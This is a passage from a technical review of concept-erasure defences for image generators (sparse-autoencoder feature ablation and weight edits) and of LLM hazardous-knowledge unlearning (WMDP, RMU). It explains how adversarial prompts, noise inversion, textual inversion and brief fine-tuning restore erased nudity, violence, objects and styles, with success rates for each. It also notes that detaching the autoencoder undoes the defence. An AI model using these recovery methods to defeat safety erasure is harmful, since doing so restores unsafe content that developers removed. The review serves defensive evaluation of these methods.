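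Switching from SAeUron's features to SAEmnesia's changes accuracy under attack by 23 to 28 points, compared with one to six points for switching from multipliers to patch replacement. Both types of edit use the same features and thresholds to find the object, so their robustness seems to depend more on detecting the object than on how they remove it. Covering more of the image didn't help either. The drop in accuracy under attack grew from 34.9 to 38.6 points when patch replacement with SAEmnesia's features overwrote positions up to two steps from a detection instead of one.

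Patch replacement also leaves far fewer artifacts, yet the attack did no worse against it. If grey smears and other damage mainly caused the lucky guesses, the attack should have succeeded less often on cleaner pictures. This doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because a clean picture of an empty field also gives the classifier no object to recognise.

Cassano and colleagues suggest that SAEmnesia resists attacks better because training ties each concept firmly to one feature, and an adversarial prompt has a harder time disrupting that link. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis. SAEmnesia also preserves more of the other objects and styles than SAeUron does, so its robustness doesn't seem to come from damaging other content.

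### Prompts built without the defended model

Cassano and colleagues ran a second attack, Ring-A-Bell, which lowered SAeUron's unlearning accuracy only from 82.0% to 79.5% and SAEmnesia's from 97.5% to 97.0%. The published version of Ring-A-Bell targets nudity and styles, so they had to adapt it to objects. For each object, they had a language model write seven pairs of prompts, one with the object and one without. They extracted a concept vector from the difference between the two sets, then used a genetic algorithm to find text that matches it.

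SAEmnesia presents the Ring-A-Bell result as evidence that its advantage extends beyond white-box attacks. But Ring-A-Bell is a transferred attack and can't adjust to the features that the defence suppresses. RECE, a weight edit, also blocked most Ring-A-Bell prompts, but not the attacks that searched on the edited model. For SAeUron, the gap between 79.5% and 34.2% reflects the difference between a transferred attack and one that uses the defended model, plus whatever part of the 34.2% comes from lucky guesses.

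The Ring-A-Bell test also lacks a baseline, because Cassano and colleagues don't report how often the undefended model draws the object when given these prompts. If the original model rarely draws a bear from a string of odd words, the classifier will rarely find one in the defended model's images either, and unlearning accuracy will be high whether or not the defence works.

### Nudity under a tuned attack

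The strongest result for feature ablation concerns nudity. Cywiński and Deja used the 143 prompts of the UnlearnDiffAtk benchmark, all of which produce nudity in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how often each defended model produced nudity before and after the attack tuned each prompt. SAeUron's rate rose from 0% to 1.40%, or about two prompts, while ESD's rose from 20.42% to 76.05%.

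The scoring problem is much smaller for nudity than for objects. A nudity detector can return no detections, whereas the object classifier always assigns one of its labels, so repeatedly checking an empty or damaged image for nudity is unlikely to produce many false successes. This may explain part of the gap between SAeUron's results on nudity and on objects.

SAeUron also suppresses far more features for nudity than for styles or objects. It uses one feature per denoising step for a style and up to 30 for an object in the version with the stronger multipliers, but Cassano and colleagues report that it needs 205 to achieve its results on nudity. Suppressing so many features leaves an attacker fewer ways to bring nudity back. SAEmnesia needs only two features, but with a multiplier of −600. Neither paper on SAEmnesia's features reports an attack on nudity in its main results, so it's unclear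 whether suppressing two features would resist attacks as well as suppressing 205.

The fine-tuned models in the same comparison have very different failure rates. UCE, RECE and MACE fail in about three quarters of attempts or more. AdvUnlearn fails in 21.13%, SalUn in 11.27%, and Scissorhands, which changes the weights most sensitive to the concept, in 7.04%. EraseDiff, which treats forgetting as a constrained optimisation problem, fails in 2.11%, about one prompt more than SAeUron. So ablation clearly beats the typical weight edit in this test, but its lead over EraseDiff is too small to be meaningful.

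SAeUron has a clearer advantage in retention. After erasing nudity, it scores 14.37 on the standard measure of image quality for ordinary captions, close to the original model's 14.04 (lower is better). The weight-based methods that resist the attack well tend to do more damage. When erasing styles from UnlearnCanvas, Scissorhands keeps only 43% of objects and EraseDiff only 74% of other styles, while SAeUron keeps about 99% of both. SalUn's images also get much worse when it erases nudity.

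Weaknesses in the quality score and the attack limit this advantage. Ordinary captions seldom activate the nudity features, so the quality score barely measures how the edit affects images in which it does act. Ablating nudity can ruin those images, which also lowers the detection count. The attack may have had poor gradients and an unsuitable objective. It also ran for only 40 steps, and a longer search would show whether 1.40% is close to the limit.

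SAeUron succeeds at removing nudity but largely fails on broader kinds of unsafe content, even without an attack. When Cywiński and Deja tested it on all I2P categories, a classifier flagged 44.6% of its images, compared with 46.9% of the original model's. Receler, a small trained add-on, lowered the figure to 26.4%. For violence, SAeUron's rate was slightly higher than the original model's. Cywiński and Deja explain that SAeUron's features correspond to visible things, such as a cat's ears or whiskers, whereas hate and harassment have no single appearance.

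### Fixed prompts and the MACE comparison

Kim and Ghadiyaram's Concept Steerers, which suppresses features in the text encoder, also has low attack success rates for nudity. These rates are much weaker evidence, because Kim and Ghadiyaram ran four published sets of prompts unchanged through each defence.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
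| No erasure | 88.10% | 95.70% | 98.70% | 69.70% | 87.05% |
| ESD | 28.42% | 12.70% | 9.27% | 15.49% | 16.47% |
| UCE | 10.87% | 17.70% | 29.93% | 9.86% | 17.09% |
| RECE | 4.91% | 13.30% | 21.77% | 5.63% | 11.40% |
| Negative prompt | 31.68% | 44.44% | 24.00% | 7.80% | 26.98% |
| Concept Steerers | 7.02% | 6.00% | 1.99% | 2.11% | 4.28% |
| MACE | 0.70% | 0.50% | 2.72% | 2.82% | 1.68% |

Kim and Ghadiyaram describe their method, Concept Steerers, as the most robust on average, but MACE, which is fine-tuned, has a lower average in their table. Most of MACE's lead comes from Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. On the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, nudity appeared about 60 times with Concept Steerers and five times with MACE. Concept Steerers did better by about one image on each of the other two sets.

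MACE does follow ordinary prompts less closely. It scores 28.7 for matching images to captions, compared with 30.8 for Concept Steerers and 31.3 for the undefended model. But its general image quality is slightly better than that of Concept Steerers, so damage to the model doesn't obviously explain its lower attack success rate.

The comparison would be more informative if the prompts had been tuned to each defence. Other researchers built the P4D set by attacking ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion, so its prompts were designed to defeat those two methods but not Concept Steerers or MACE. Kim and Ghadiyaram also describe their 142 UnlearnDiffAtk prompts as adversarial, but the results look more like those for the benchmark's original prompts, before any tuning. The next table compares their figures with those Cywiński and Deja give for the same attack. It includes SAFREE, which changes the prompt's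 embedding at run time to filter out unsafe words.

| Method | Fixed prompts, Kim and Ghadiyaram | Before tuning, Cywiński and Deja | After tuning, Cywiński and Deja |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 15.49% | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| UCE | 9.86% | 21.83% | 79.58% |
| RECE | 5.63% | 13.38% | 75.42% |
| MACE | 2.82% | 9.10% | 74.57% |
| SAFREE | 10.56% | 26.06% | 85.59% |
| Concept Steerers | 2.11% | – | – |
| SAeUron | – | 0.00% | 1.40% |

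MACE is close to the best method on fixed prompts, but it fails three times out of four when the attack optimises the prompts against it. The averages for MACE (1.68%) and Concept Steerers (4.28%) are therefore not evidence that fine-tuning and ablation in the text encoder, respectively, resist an attacker who knows the defence.

A tuned attack raises SAFREE's failure rate from 26% to 86%. This is a rough guide to how Concept Steerers might fare, because both methods change the encoded prompt and leave the denoising network alone. Concept Steerers may be equally vulnerable, since a strong enough nudity signal could survive its fixed subtraction. Kim and Ghadiyaram didn't search for prompts that carry such a signal.

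Kim and Ghadiyaram also adjusted the strength of the edit to the test, using −0.5 for I2P and −0.7 for the adversarial prompts and for violence, though they didn't tune it separately for each attack. On I2P, weakening the edit from −0.5 to −0.1 raised the share of images with nudity from 0.36% to 2.59%. A real service doesn't know which prompts are adversarial, so it would have to apply the stronger setting to everyone, and they report no separate image-quality score for that setting.

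Even the stronger setting works poorly against violence. With the autoencoder attached to the tenth layer of the text encoder, 43.7% of images from Ring-A-Bell's 750 violent prompts still contained violence. Attaching it to the fourth layer raised that to 85.5%. These prompts were again ready-made, so a search aimed at the defence could probably find prompts that produce violent images more often.

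### Comparing scores from different set-ups

These attack success rates aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. The same attack succeeded 66% of the time against SAeUron for objects, and 16.6% of the time against ESD-u in tests by Lu and colleagues. But Lu and colleagues used different objects, included three artistic styles, and had a different classifier decide what counted as a recovery. The SAeUron test used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas, with a classifier trained on that benchmark's images. Either the model or the classifier could account for much of the difference.

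A method's robustness can change with the base model, as AEGIS's did. Ablation also needs a new autoencoder for each new base model, and that autoencoder may divide concepts into features differently. When Cassano and colleagues applied SAEmnesia to SDXL Turbo, a newer image model, unlearning accuracy on objects was only 63.6% before any attack. They warn that this figure is noisy because the classifiers were trained on images from a different model.

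Nudity results depend on the detector's cutoff. Kim and Ghadiyaram count a detection when NudeNet is at least 45% confident, while Cywiński and Deja require 60% in their I2P test. The lower cutoff flags more nudity in the same images, whether or not the model is defended. Mansi and colleagues, using a different set-up, found that an attack succeeded against SAeUron 20% of the time, which is another reason not to treat 1.40% as a general failure rate.

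Even figures in the same table may not come from identical tests. Kim and Ghadiyaram took some of their results for other methods from an earlier paper. The P4D percentages for MACE, UCE and RECE correspond to whole numbers of images out of 147, while those for ESD and Concept Steerers correspond to whole numbers out of 151. A few missing prompts can't change the averages much, but they can easily change which method does better when one has three failures and another has four.

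For nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues and Cywiński and Deja report almost identical attack success rates for each of two methods, UCE (79.6%) and SalUn (11.3%), and their figures for ESD and RECE differ by about three points. It is therefore reasonable to compare SAeUron's 1.40% with the 8.5% that Li and colleagues found for AEGIS, the most robust weight-based method they tested. SAeUron is more robust on this benchmark if the attack worked as well through its autoencoder as through AEGIS's edited weights.

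### Celebrities and artists

There is less evidence on real people. The styles in Cywiński and Deja's test come from UnlearnCanvas, where each style is a uniform digital filter, so resistance there may not carry over to an artist whose work varies. Tian and colleagues erase celebrities and artists with their text-encoder method, Interpret-then-Deactivate, and claim that it withstands adversarial prompts designed to get around content filters. But their stated goal for robustness is only that the erasure work for synonyms of the target as well as its exact name, which is a much easier test than a search for adversarial prompts.

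Adversarial prompts may avoid the edit, because the method's gate applies it only when the reconstruction error is below the threshold. These prompts often contain meaningless fragments, which the autoencoder would probably reconstruct badly, so the gate would leave them unedited.

Textual inversion would test this directly. The learned embedding for a celebrity goes through the text encoder like any other word, so the autoencoder would process it. But nothing in the autoencoder's training data corresponds to that embedding. If the reconstruction error were large, the gate would let it through, and the unchanged denoising network could draw the celebrity's face.

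Testing the other ablation methods with inversion would be just as informative. The attacks in the SAeUron, SAEmnesia and Concept Steerers papers all use text prompts, so their low success rates don't measure resistance to inversion, the kind of search that did the most damage to many weight edits.

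## Recovery through images, noise and changes to the model

The attacks described so far all use the text prompt or an embedding that replaces a word in it. Someone with a copy of the model can also give it an unfinished picture, choose its starting noise or train it further. Researchers have tried all of these on models with edited weights, but apparently not on models protected by feature ablation, so the results mainly show which tests ablation still needs.

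### Steering away or destroying

Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that make a model avoid a concept it could still draw and methods that destroy its ability to draw the concept. ESD should cause avoidance, because it reverses the push that the concept's name gives to sampling. Gradient ascent should destroy the ability, because it makes the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept.

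If this is right, a model that only avoids a concept should draw it again when something other than the prompt brings the image close to it, while a model that has lost the concept should still fail. The two should also draw different things in the concept's place. A model that has lost the concept is still guided by the prompt, so it should draw the nearest thing it can, whereas a model that steers away from the concept isn't guided toward anything in particular.

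Lu and colleagues checked the substitutes by erasing concepts at increasing strengths and measuring how far the pictures moved from the originals. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the pictures moved steadily away and often converged on one alternative. With ESD, they changed more abruptly and the alternatives varied. This fits the hypothesis, but they acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so the recovery tests are stronger evidence.

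### Unfinished pictures and extra noise

In the most informative test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. Lu and colleagues did this with the same seven weight-based methods and 13 concepts as in their prompt searches. In another test, the erased model runs all 50 steps, but the sampler adds extra random noise after each one. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept.

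| Method | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The original model draws these concepts 78.0% of the time without help, so UCE's 62.1% is about four fifths of full recovery. Some of that could come from the original model's head start. The gradient-ascent models get the same head start and recover only 3.2%, which suggests that the head start contributes little. But these models also draw unrelated concepts badly, so they might have failed to finish any picture. Having each model finish pictures of unrelated concepts would help to separate these two explanations for the low recovery.

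STEREO and the task vector were almost equally resistant to textual inversion, but the task vector is more resistant when the attack starts from a half-finished picture. When the original model runs ten steps instead of five, STEREO's rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2%, while the task vector's reaches only 6.1%. STEREO trains against adversarial prompts, not half-finished pictures. The task vector may do better because its training signal contains no prompt.

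For the noise test, Lu and colleagues tried seven noise levels and kept the image that best matched the concept's name, so these rates reflect several attempts. Standard samplers that add an ordinary amount of randomness also restored the concept in about 13% of images for ESD-u, 17% to 18% for UCE and 20% to 21% for ESD-x, whereas the deterministic sampler rarely did. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can change the sampler without example pictures or optimisation. Extra noise sometimes brought back churches when both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed.

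*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that standard unlearning suppresses the main region of starting noise that leads to a concept but leaves smaller regions that still produce it. A user who repeats an ordinary request often enough may get noise from one of these regions by chance.

Inpainting results are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues masked part of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the original model, but it scored the whole picture, including the part the model didn't draw. A similarity score for the masked area alone was 24.8 for gradient ascent and 23.9 for ESD-u, the reverse of their order on the other tests, so inpainting is weak evidence of which method erases more. The sample images are more informative, and they show that the task vector model filled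 in a recognisable *Starry Night* despite its resistance to inversion.

In the last test, Lu and colleagues used classifier guidance. They trained a small classifier to estimate, from a noisy latent, the probability that the picture contains the erased concept. At each step, they moved the latent in the direction that raised this probability. Their project page shows the technique recovering concepts from models that had resisted other tests, but it gives no success rates. Because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, some of what appears to be recovered from the model could come from the classifier.

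### A text-encoder edit under the same tests

Lee and colleagues ran two of these tests on their method HiRM, which edits only the text encoder. The classifier detected the erased concept in 9.4% of pictures finished after five steps and in 7.0% with extra noise. It also recognised 81.1% of unrelated concepts, compared with roughly 52% for gradient ascent and STEREO.

That looks like the best balance of robustness and retention in this group, but Lee and colleagues report the first test only for five steps, where STEREO also looked strong. They also took the other methods' scores from Lu and colleagues, whose tests put the original model at only about 78% on these concepts. An edited model is unlikely to beat the original by three points, so the two teams' measurements probably differ a little.

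It is also odd that HiRM resists at all, since its denoising network can still generate every concept. It probably resists because both tests keep the concept's name in the prompt, and HiRM turns that name into a misleading embedding that steers the image away from the concept. HiRM should offer little protection with an empty prompt, which contains no name to alter.

By the same reasoning, the feature ablation methods that act in the text encoder, Concept Steerers and Interpret-then-Deactivate, should be as vulnerable as HiRM, which also acts there. SAeUron, another feature ablation method, might suppress a half-finished cat that the original model had started, because its features respond to the picture as well as the prompt. This is a prediction that the completion test could easily check.

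### Starting noise computed from a picture

Inversion computes starting noise backwards from a picture, so it doesn't need a prompt. *M-ErasureBench* compares inversion with prompts and learned embeddings as ways to recover concepts erased by ESD, UCE and Receler, using ten everyday categories such as airplanes and cats. The table shows how often an object detector found the erased object. Both rows for starting noise use an empty prompt.

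| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise computed with the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise computed with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

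Receler's adversarial training protects it from Ring-A-Bell and from transferred embeddings, but not from noise chosen by an attacker. For UCE, it makes no difference which model computes the noise. UCE changes only how the network processes prompts, so with an empty prompt the edited network probably behaves almost exactly like the original.

The embedding rows also show that results from transferred attacks can be misleading. Small random changes to the example pictures raised the transferred embeddings' success rate against ESD from 41.2% to 74.0%, even though the attack still had no access to the erased model.

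The rates above 90% almost certainly overstate how much of the concept these models retain. The starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it has room to encode the picture itself. *TINA* and its successor examine this problem more closely. An exact inversion step from latent z_{t−1} to the noisier z_t has to satisfy

z_t = a · z_{t−1} + b · ε(z_t, ∅)

where a and b are known constants. The unknown z_t appears on both sides, so standard inversion uses the noise estimate for z_{t−1} instead. With an empty prompt, the resulting errors build up and the reconstruction loses details such as an artist's style. TINA adjusts z_t by gradient descent until the two sides agree.

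This improves the reconstructions, but they may not reflect what the model has retained. TINA+, an August 2026 extension of *TINA*, found that unconstrained inversion can make even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, reproduce the target picture. TINA+ therefore penalises paths on which the latent's overall magnitude falls far below what diffusion would produce at that noise level. It still recovered concepts across twelve erasure methods, which is better evidence that visual information remains in the erased models' weights. Its survey of earlier work lists Safe Latent Diffusion and twelve methods that change or add weights, but no feature ablation.

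M-ErasureBench uses standard inversion without this constraint. The attack is also of limited use by itself, because the attacker must already have a picture of the concept and mostly gets the same picture back. It matters more for image editing, where a user starts with a real picture and asks for a new version.

An inversion test of SAeUron would need the same safeguard. If an untrained network can reproduce a picture from suitable noise, the original network with a few features suppressed probably can too. A successful inversion would then be only weak evidence that the ablation had failed to block the concept.

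### Adding a second defence

M-ErasureBench also proposes a run-time defence, IRECE, for models with edited weights. About a fifth of the way through sampling, IRECE uses cross-attention to find the positions in the picture that respond most strongly to the concept's name. It then replaces the latent there with fresh noise:

new x = (1 − M) · x + M · ξ

M is 1 at the selected positions and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is random noise. The erased model then draws something else at the selected positions. In the hardest test, with noise computed on the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered recovery from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

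Like Cassano and colleagues' patch replacement, IRECE locates a concept and overwrites it, but it edits the latent instead of internal features. Its results are encouraging for run-time defences against image-based attacks. However, the attack computed its noise with IRECE switched off, so this was a transferred attack, and the objects still came back in a third to a half of cases.

Lee and colleagues combined HiRM with fine-tuned denoising networks on Flux. Adding HiRM to ESD lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate on nudity from 41.1% to 12.6%, with almost no change in how well ordinary images matched their captions. On its own, HiRM is less impressive against UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches on the defended model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this attack recovered nudity from HiRM's two versions in 19.0% and 22.5% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for SalUn and 41.0% for MACE.

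Combining defences doesn't always help. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) added existing training-free defences to an unlearned model and found only marginal gains on violence and worse results on nudity. Its explanation is that unlearned models don't respond to explicit negative prompts. If the word "nudity" no longer evokes nudity in the model, subtracting the word's effect removes nothing useful. Replacing the word with an embedding that still evoked the concept made the guidance work better.

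Feature ablation on top of a weight edit could have a similar problem. Weight edits can weaken the features that an autoencoder learned from the original model. If those features fall below SAeUron's thresholds but the model still generates the concept in another way, the ablation will never activate. A developer who wants both defences may have to train the autoencoder on the edited model.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test for remnants

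Features can also help to restore a concept. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used sparse autoencoders to audit models that six weight-based methods had edited, including ESD, UCE and MACE. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog", and trained autoencoders at the three blocks of the original network that responded most to the difference. At each block, they picked ten features that responded to the concept in the original model but much less in the edited one. Then they added those features back while the edited model ran:

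new h = h + α · σ · (W_dec · π)

Here h is the edited model's activation, π holds the average amount by which the concept raised each chosen feature in the original model, σ undoes the autoencoder's scaling, and α sets the strength. The prompts and weights stay the same. The control adds the same amounts to randomly chosen features.

Of 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 were suitable for the audit. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a significance test. Concepts were recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations. These were 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

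The total of 40 is generous because it counts a case if either of two rules for choosing blocks worked. Separately, the rules succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, partly because earlier test results had influenced their choices. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images of cats with a UCE model, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with 76% in the exploratory test. Random features produced no detections. A similar trial on FLUX gave 11 of 48, only slightly more than the 8 of 48 for random features. Some detections were also doubtful, such as images with cat fur but no cat.

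A deeper problem with treating this as evidence of remnants is that the added features carry information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The audit shows that the rest of the edited network can still turn "cat" features into an image of a cat. That is compatible with avoidance, but Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept the edited weights retain.

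The audit didn't test feature ablation as a defence, but it did use SAeUron's feature-selection rule in reverse, to restore concepts. With the better rule for choosing blocks, features selected this way restored concepts in 35% of images on average, compared with 40% for Shi and colleagues' own selection and 2% for random features. In a separate comparison on cats, SAeUron's selection did better, at 21 of 48 against 8 of 48. This suggests that SAeUron's rule finds features the network uses to draw a concept, which favours ablation. The results don't show that the network needs those features, and an attacker would look for ways to restore the concept without them.

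The results for styles are less encouraging. Adding the full average difference in activations, without an autoencoder, restored styles in 37% of images, while adding Shi and colleagues' features restored them in 24%. The full difference brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the small sets of features mostly failed to do. Real artists' styles may therefore involve many more features than the one SAeUron suppresses at each denoising step to remove an UnlearnCanvas style.

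### Training the concept back in

An attacker who can change the weights can try to recover an erased concept more directly. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned models from which ESD or UCE had erased ten objects, and measured how often a classifier recognised each object. They used two attacks. One was DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching a model a specific subject from a few pictures. The other, which they call ESD-Attack, reverses ESD's training.

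| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After ESD-Attack | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| Original model | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Each attack took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card when they timed it on one object. For ESD, the reverse attack restored the objects completely, but this result may be close to trivial. It trains the erased model towards

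target = ε(z, c*) + γ · ( ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) )

where c is the erased concept, such as a church, and c* is a broader one, such as a building. In the earlier example, ESD changed the estimate for "Van Gogh" from 0.5 to −0.1, with 0.2 for the empty prompt. If the attack took its estimates from the erased model, the bracket would be −0.3, and training would push the model even further from Van Gogh. The target must therefore come from a model that can still draw the concept, and Liu and Zhang's notation points the same way. An attacker who has that model doesn't need the erased one.

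DreamBooth needs only pictures, which makes it the more realistic attack. But it can also teach a model subjects it has never seen, and Liu and Zhang didn't measure how fast it would teach an unfamiliar object. In their style tests, images from the ESD model scored 0.971 for similarity to Caravaggio's style after DreamBooth, compared with 0.226 for the original model. Recovering an old ability can't explain a score that high, so the new training must have contributed a lot.

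A more recent comparison supports the view that fine-tuning restores many erased concepts quickly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) trained small add-on matrices (LoRA modules) on pictures in Van Gogh's style while keeping the weights of the erased models fixed. After 100 training steps with one picture each, the erasure still worked in only 1.5% to 18.5% of images for four methods, including ESD and UCE. The success rate of the paper's own method, CeFlune, fell from 99% to 0%, which the paper describes as potentially useful if a developer later wants the concept back.

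AdvUnlearn was the exception, falling only from 92% to 72.5%. Its recommended version edits the text encoder, whereas the add-on matrices modify the denoising network. If the test used that version, the edited encoder stayed in place throughout, and an attacker could swap it for the original.

### Concepts that return by accident

Erased concepts can come back even if nobody is trying to recover them. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. They did the same with objects, erasing cars, ships and birds. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared before and after this harmless training. SDD is a fine-tuning method related to ESD.

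| Method | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

This is stronger evidence than the deliberate attacks provide, because the new pictures don't show the erased people or objects. Training on them can't have taught the model what those people or objects look like, so that information must have survived the erasure.

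EraseDiff was the only weight-based method that roughly matched SAeUron when UnlearnDiffAtk searched for prompts that would produce nudity. Yet harmless training almost completely reversed its erasure of objects, and the rate of unsafe images from EraseDiff models rose from 31.7% to 87.6%. Resistance to prompts is evidently a poor measure of how firmly a concept has been removed from the weights.

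UCE, by contrast, barely changes under harmless training, but textual inversion, chosen noise and DreamBooth all defeat it easily. Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that models edited with UCE, ESD, MACE or SDD sometimes drew an erased object by accident when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an airplane.

They also analysed a simplified linear model to explain the effect. In that model, some recovery is inevitable whenever the weight changes from new training overlap even slightly with the directions that the erasure suppressed. Overlap is hard to avoid because generating pictures of different celebrities uses many of the same weights.

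*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a remedy based on this kind of overlap. The method restricts weight updates to avoid the directions most likely to restore the erased concept. In the paper's example, Van Gogh's style stays erased through later training on unrelated data. If the restriction has to be applied during that later training, it will protect developers who use it but won't stop an attacker who leaves it out.

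### Downloadable models and hosted services

Feature ablation does not remove the concept from the weights, and detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. A developer can therefore correct or reverse the defence easily, but it gives a downloadable model no real protection against a user who wants the concept. Lu and colleagues note that users with enough access can get around inference-time methods, and cite a 2022 tutorial called "How to remove the safety filter in 5 seconds".

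Edits to a public text encoder are about as weak. Edits to the denoising network are more robust, but the experiments above suggest that an attacker can undo many of them with only minutes of training and some example pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most of these tests, attackers don't need even that, because anyone can download the original.

Weight edits still have some value in a downloadable model. They are part of the file, so they protect people who don't want to see the concept and wouldn't think to install a separate defence. This only works if the edit survives ordinary fine-tuning, because users routinely adapt downloaded models to their own pictures. On current evidence, UCE edits survive it, MACE edits survive it for objects, and ESD edits don't.

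When users can't modify the model, as on a hosted service, ablation is at no disadvantage to weight edits. Lee and colleagues say HiRM is intended for such deployments, which a provider or platform controls. Robustness then depends on which inputs the service accepts.

Users of a text-only service cannot supply their own starting noise, learned embeddings or partially denoised latents. If a service also edits uploaded pictures, users can supply visual context, much as the inpainting and inversion tests do. Defences that act only on the prompt are a poor choice for such a service, whether they change the text encoder's weights or ablate its features. Ablation inside the denoising network looks better suited, though nobody seems to have tested it for image editing.

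Some services also let customers fine-tune a model on their own pictures. If a concept was erased by editing the weights, this could accidentally bring it back, as in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments. An autoencoder would stay attached, but it learned its features from the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts the activations, the features and thresholds may no longer match the concept. With either defence, the company would need to repeat its erasure tests on the fine-tuned model.

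## Evidence from language models and hazardous knowledge

Researchers have attacked feature ablation in language models in two ways that they apparently haven't tried on image models. They have altered a model's activations after the ablation, and searched for small changes to a text that switch features off. They have also tested whether many fine-tuned language models can recover the removed knowledge, but they have seldom tested ablation and fine-tuning against the same attack.

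In work on language models, the concept to be removed is usually a body of knowledge, and researchers call removing it "unlearning". It is harder to check that knowledge is gone than to check that a style or a face is gone. A classifier can detect whether a generated image contains a cat, but a wrong answer from a language model doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed, because the model's activations may still contain the right answer.

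### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Most studies use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of more than 3,600 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge closely related to the dangerous details, because a public test of the details themselves would help attackers. To check this proxy, the researchers tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

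A low WMDP score doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. A model that never learned the subject scores about 25% on the four-choice questions, but so does one that retains the knowledge and answers at random because an edit has disrupted its activations. High scores after an attack are also ambiguous, because an attacker who can influence which letter the model chooses can raise the score without recovering any facts.

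### RMU scrambles activations

The standard fine-tuning method here is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which came from the WMDP team. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, give its loss as

loss = ‖ h(hazardous text) − r ‖² + α · ‖ h(ordinary text) − h_orig(ordinary text) ‖²

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model being trained, h_orig is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and r is a random vector, which developers scale up to strengthen the forgetting. Suppose one element of the activation normally lies between −3 and 3, and the matching element of r is 40. Training pushes that element toward 40 on hazardous text, and later layers, which were not trained on such large values, produce bad answers. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original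 values.

RMU changes weights in only about three layers, so any facts stored in the other layers remain. For this reason, the survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies RMU as suppression, along with methods that edit sparse autoencoder features. It reserves "removal" for methods such as gradient ascent that at least aim to delete the knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai had earlier found that deleting a single direction from an RMU model's activations restored much of the knowledge. They suggested that RMU partly works by detecting hazardous prompts and adding a large vector that overwhelms the rest of the computation. If so, RMU is close to feature ablation with the detector and the edit built into the weights.

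CUT, RMU's predecessor, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The WMDP team's early test of CUT's robustness, on a larger model, was encouraging but used only two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity. The team ran a gradient search for text that would draw out the answers. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the CUT model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

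### Clamping features in small models

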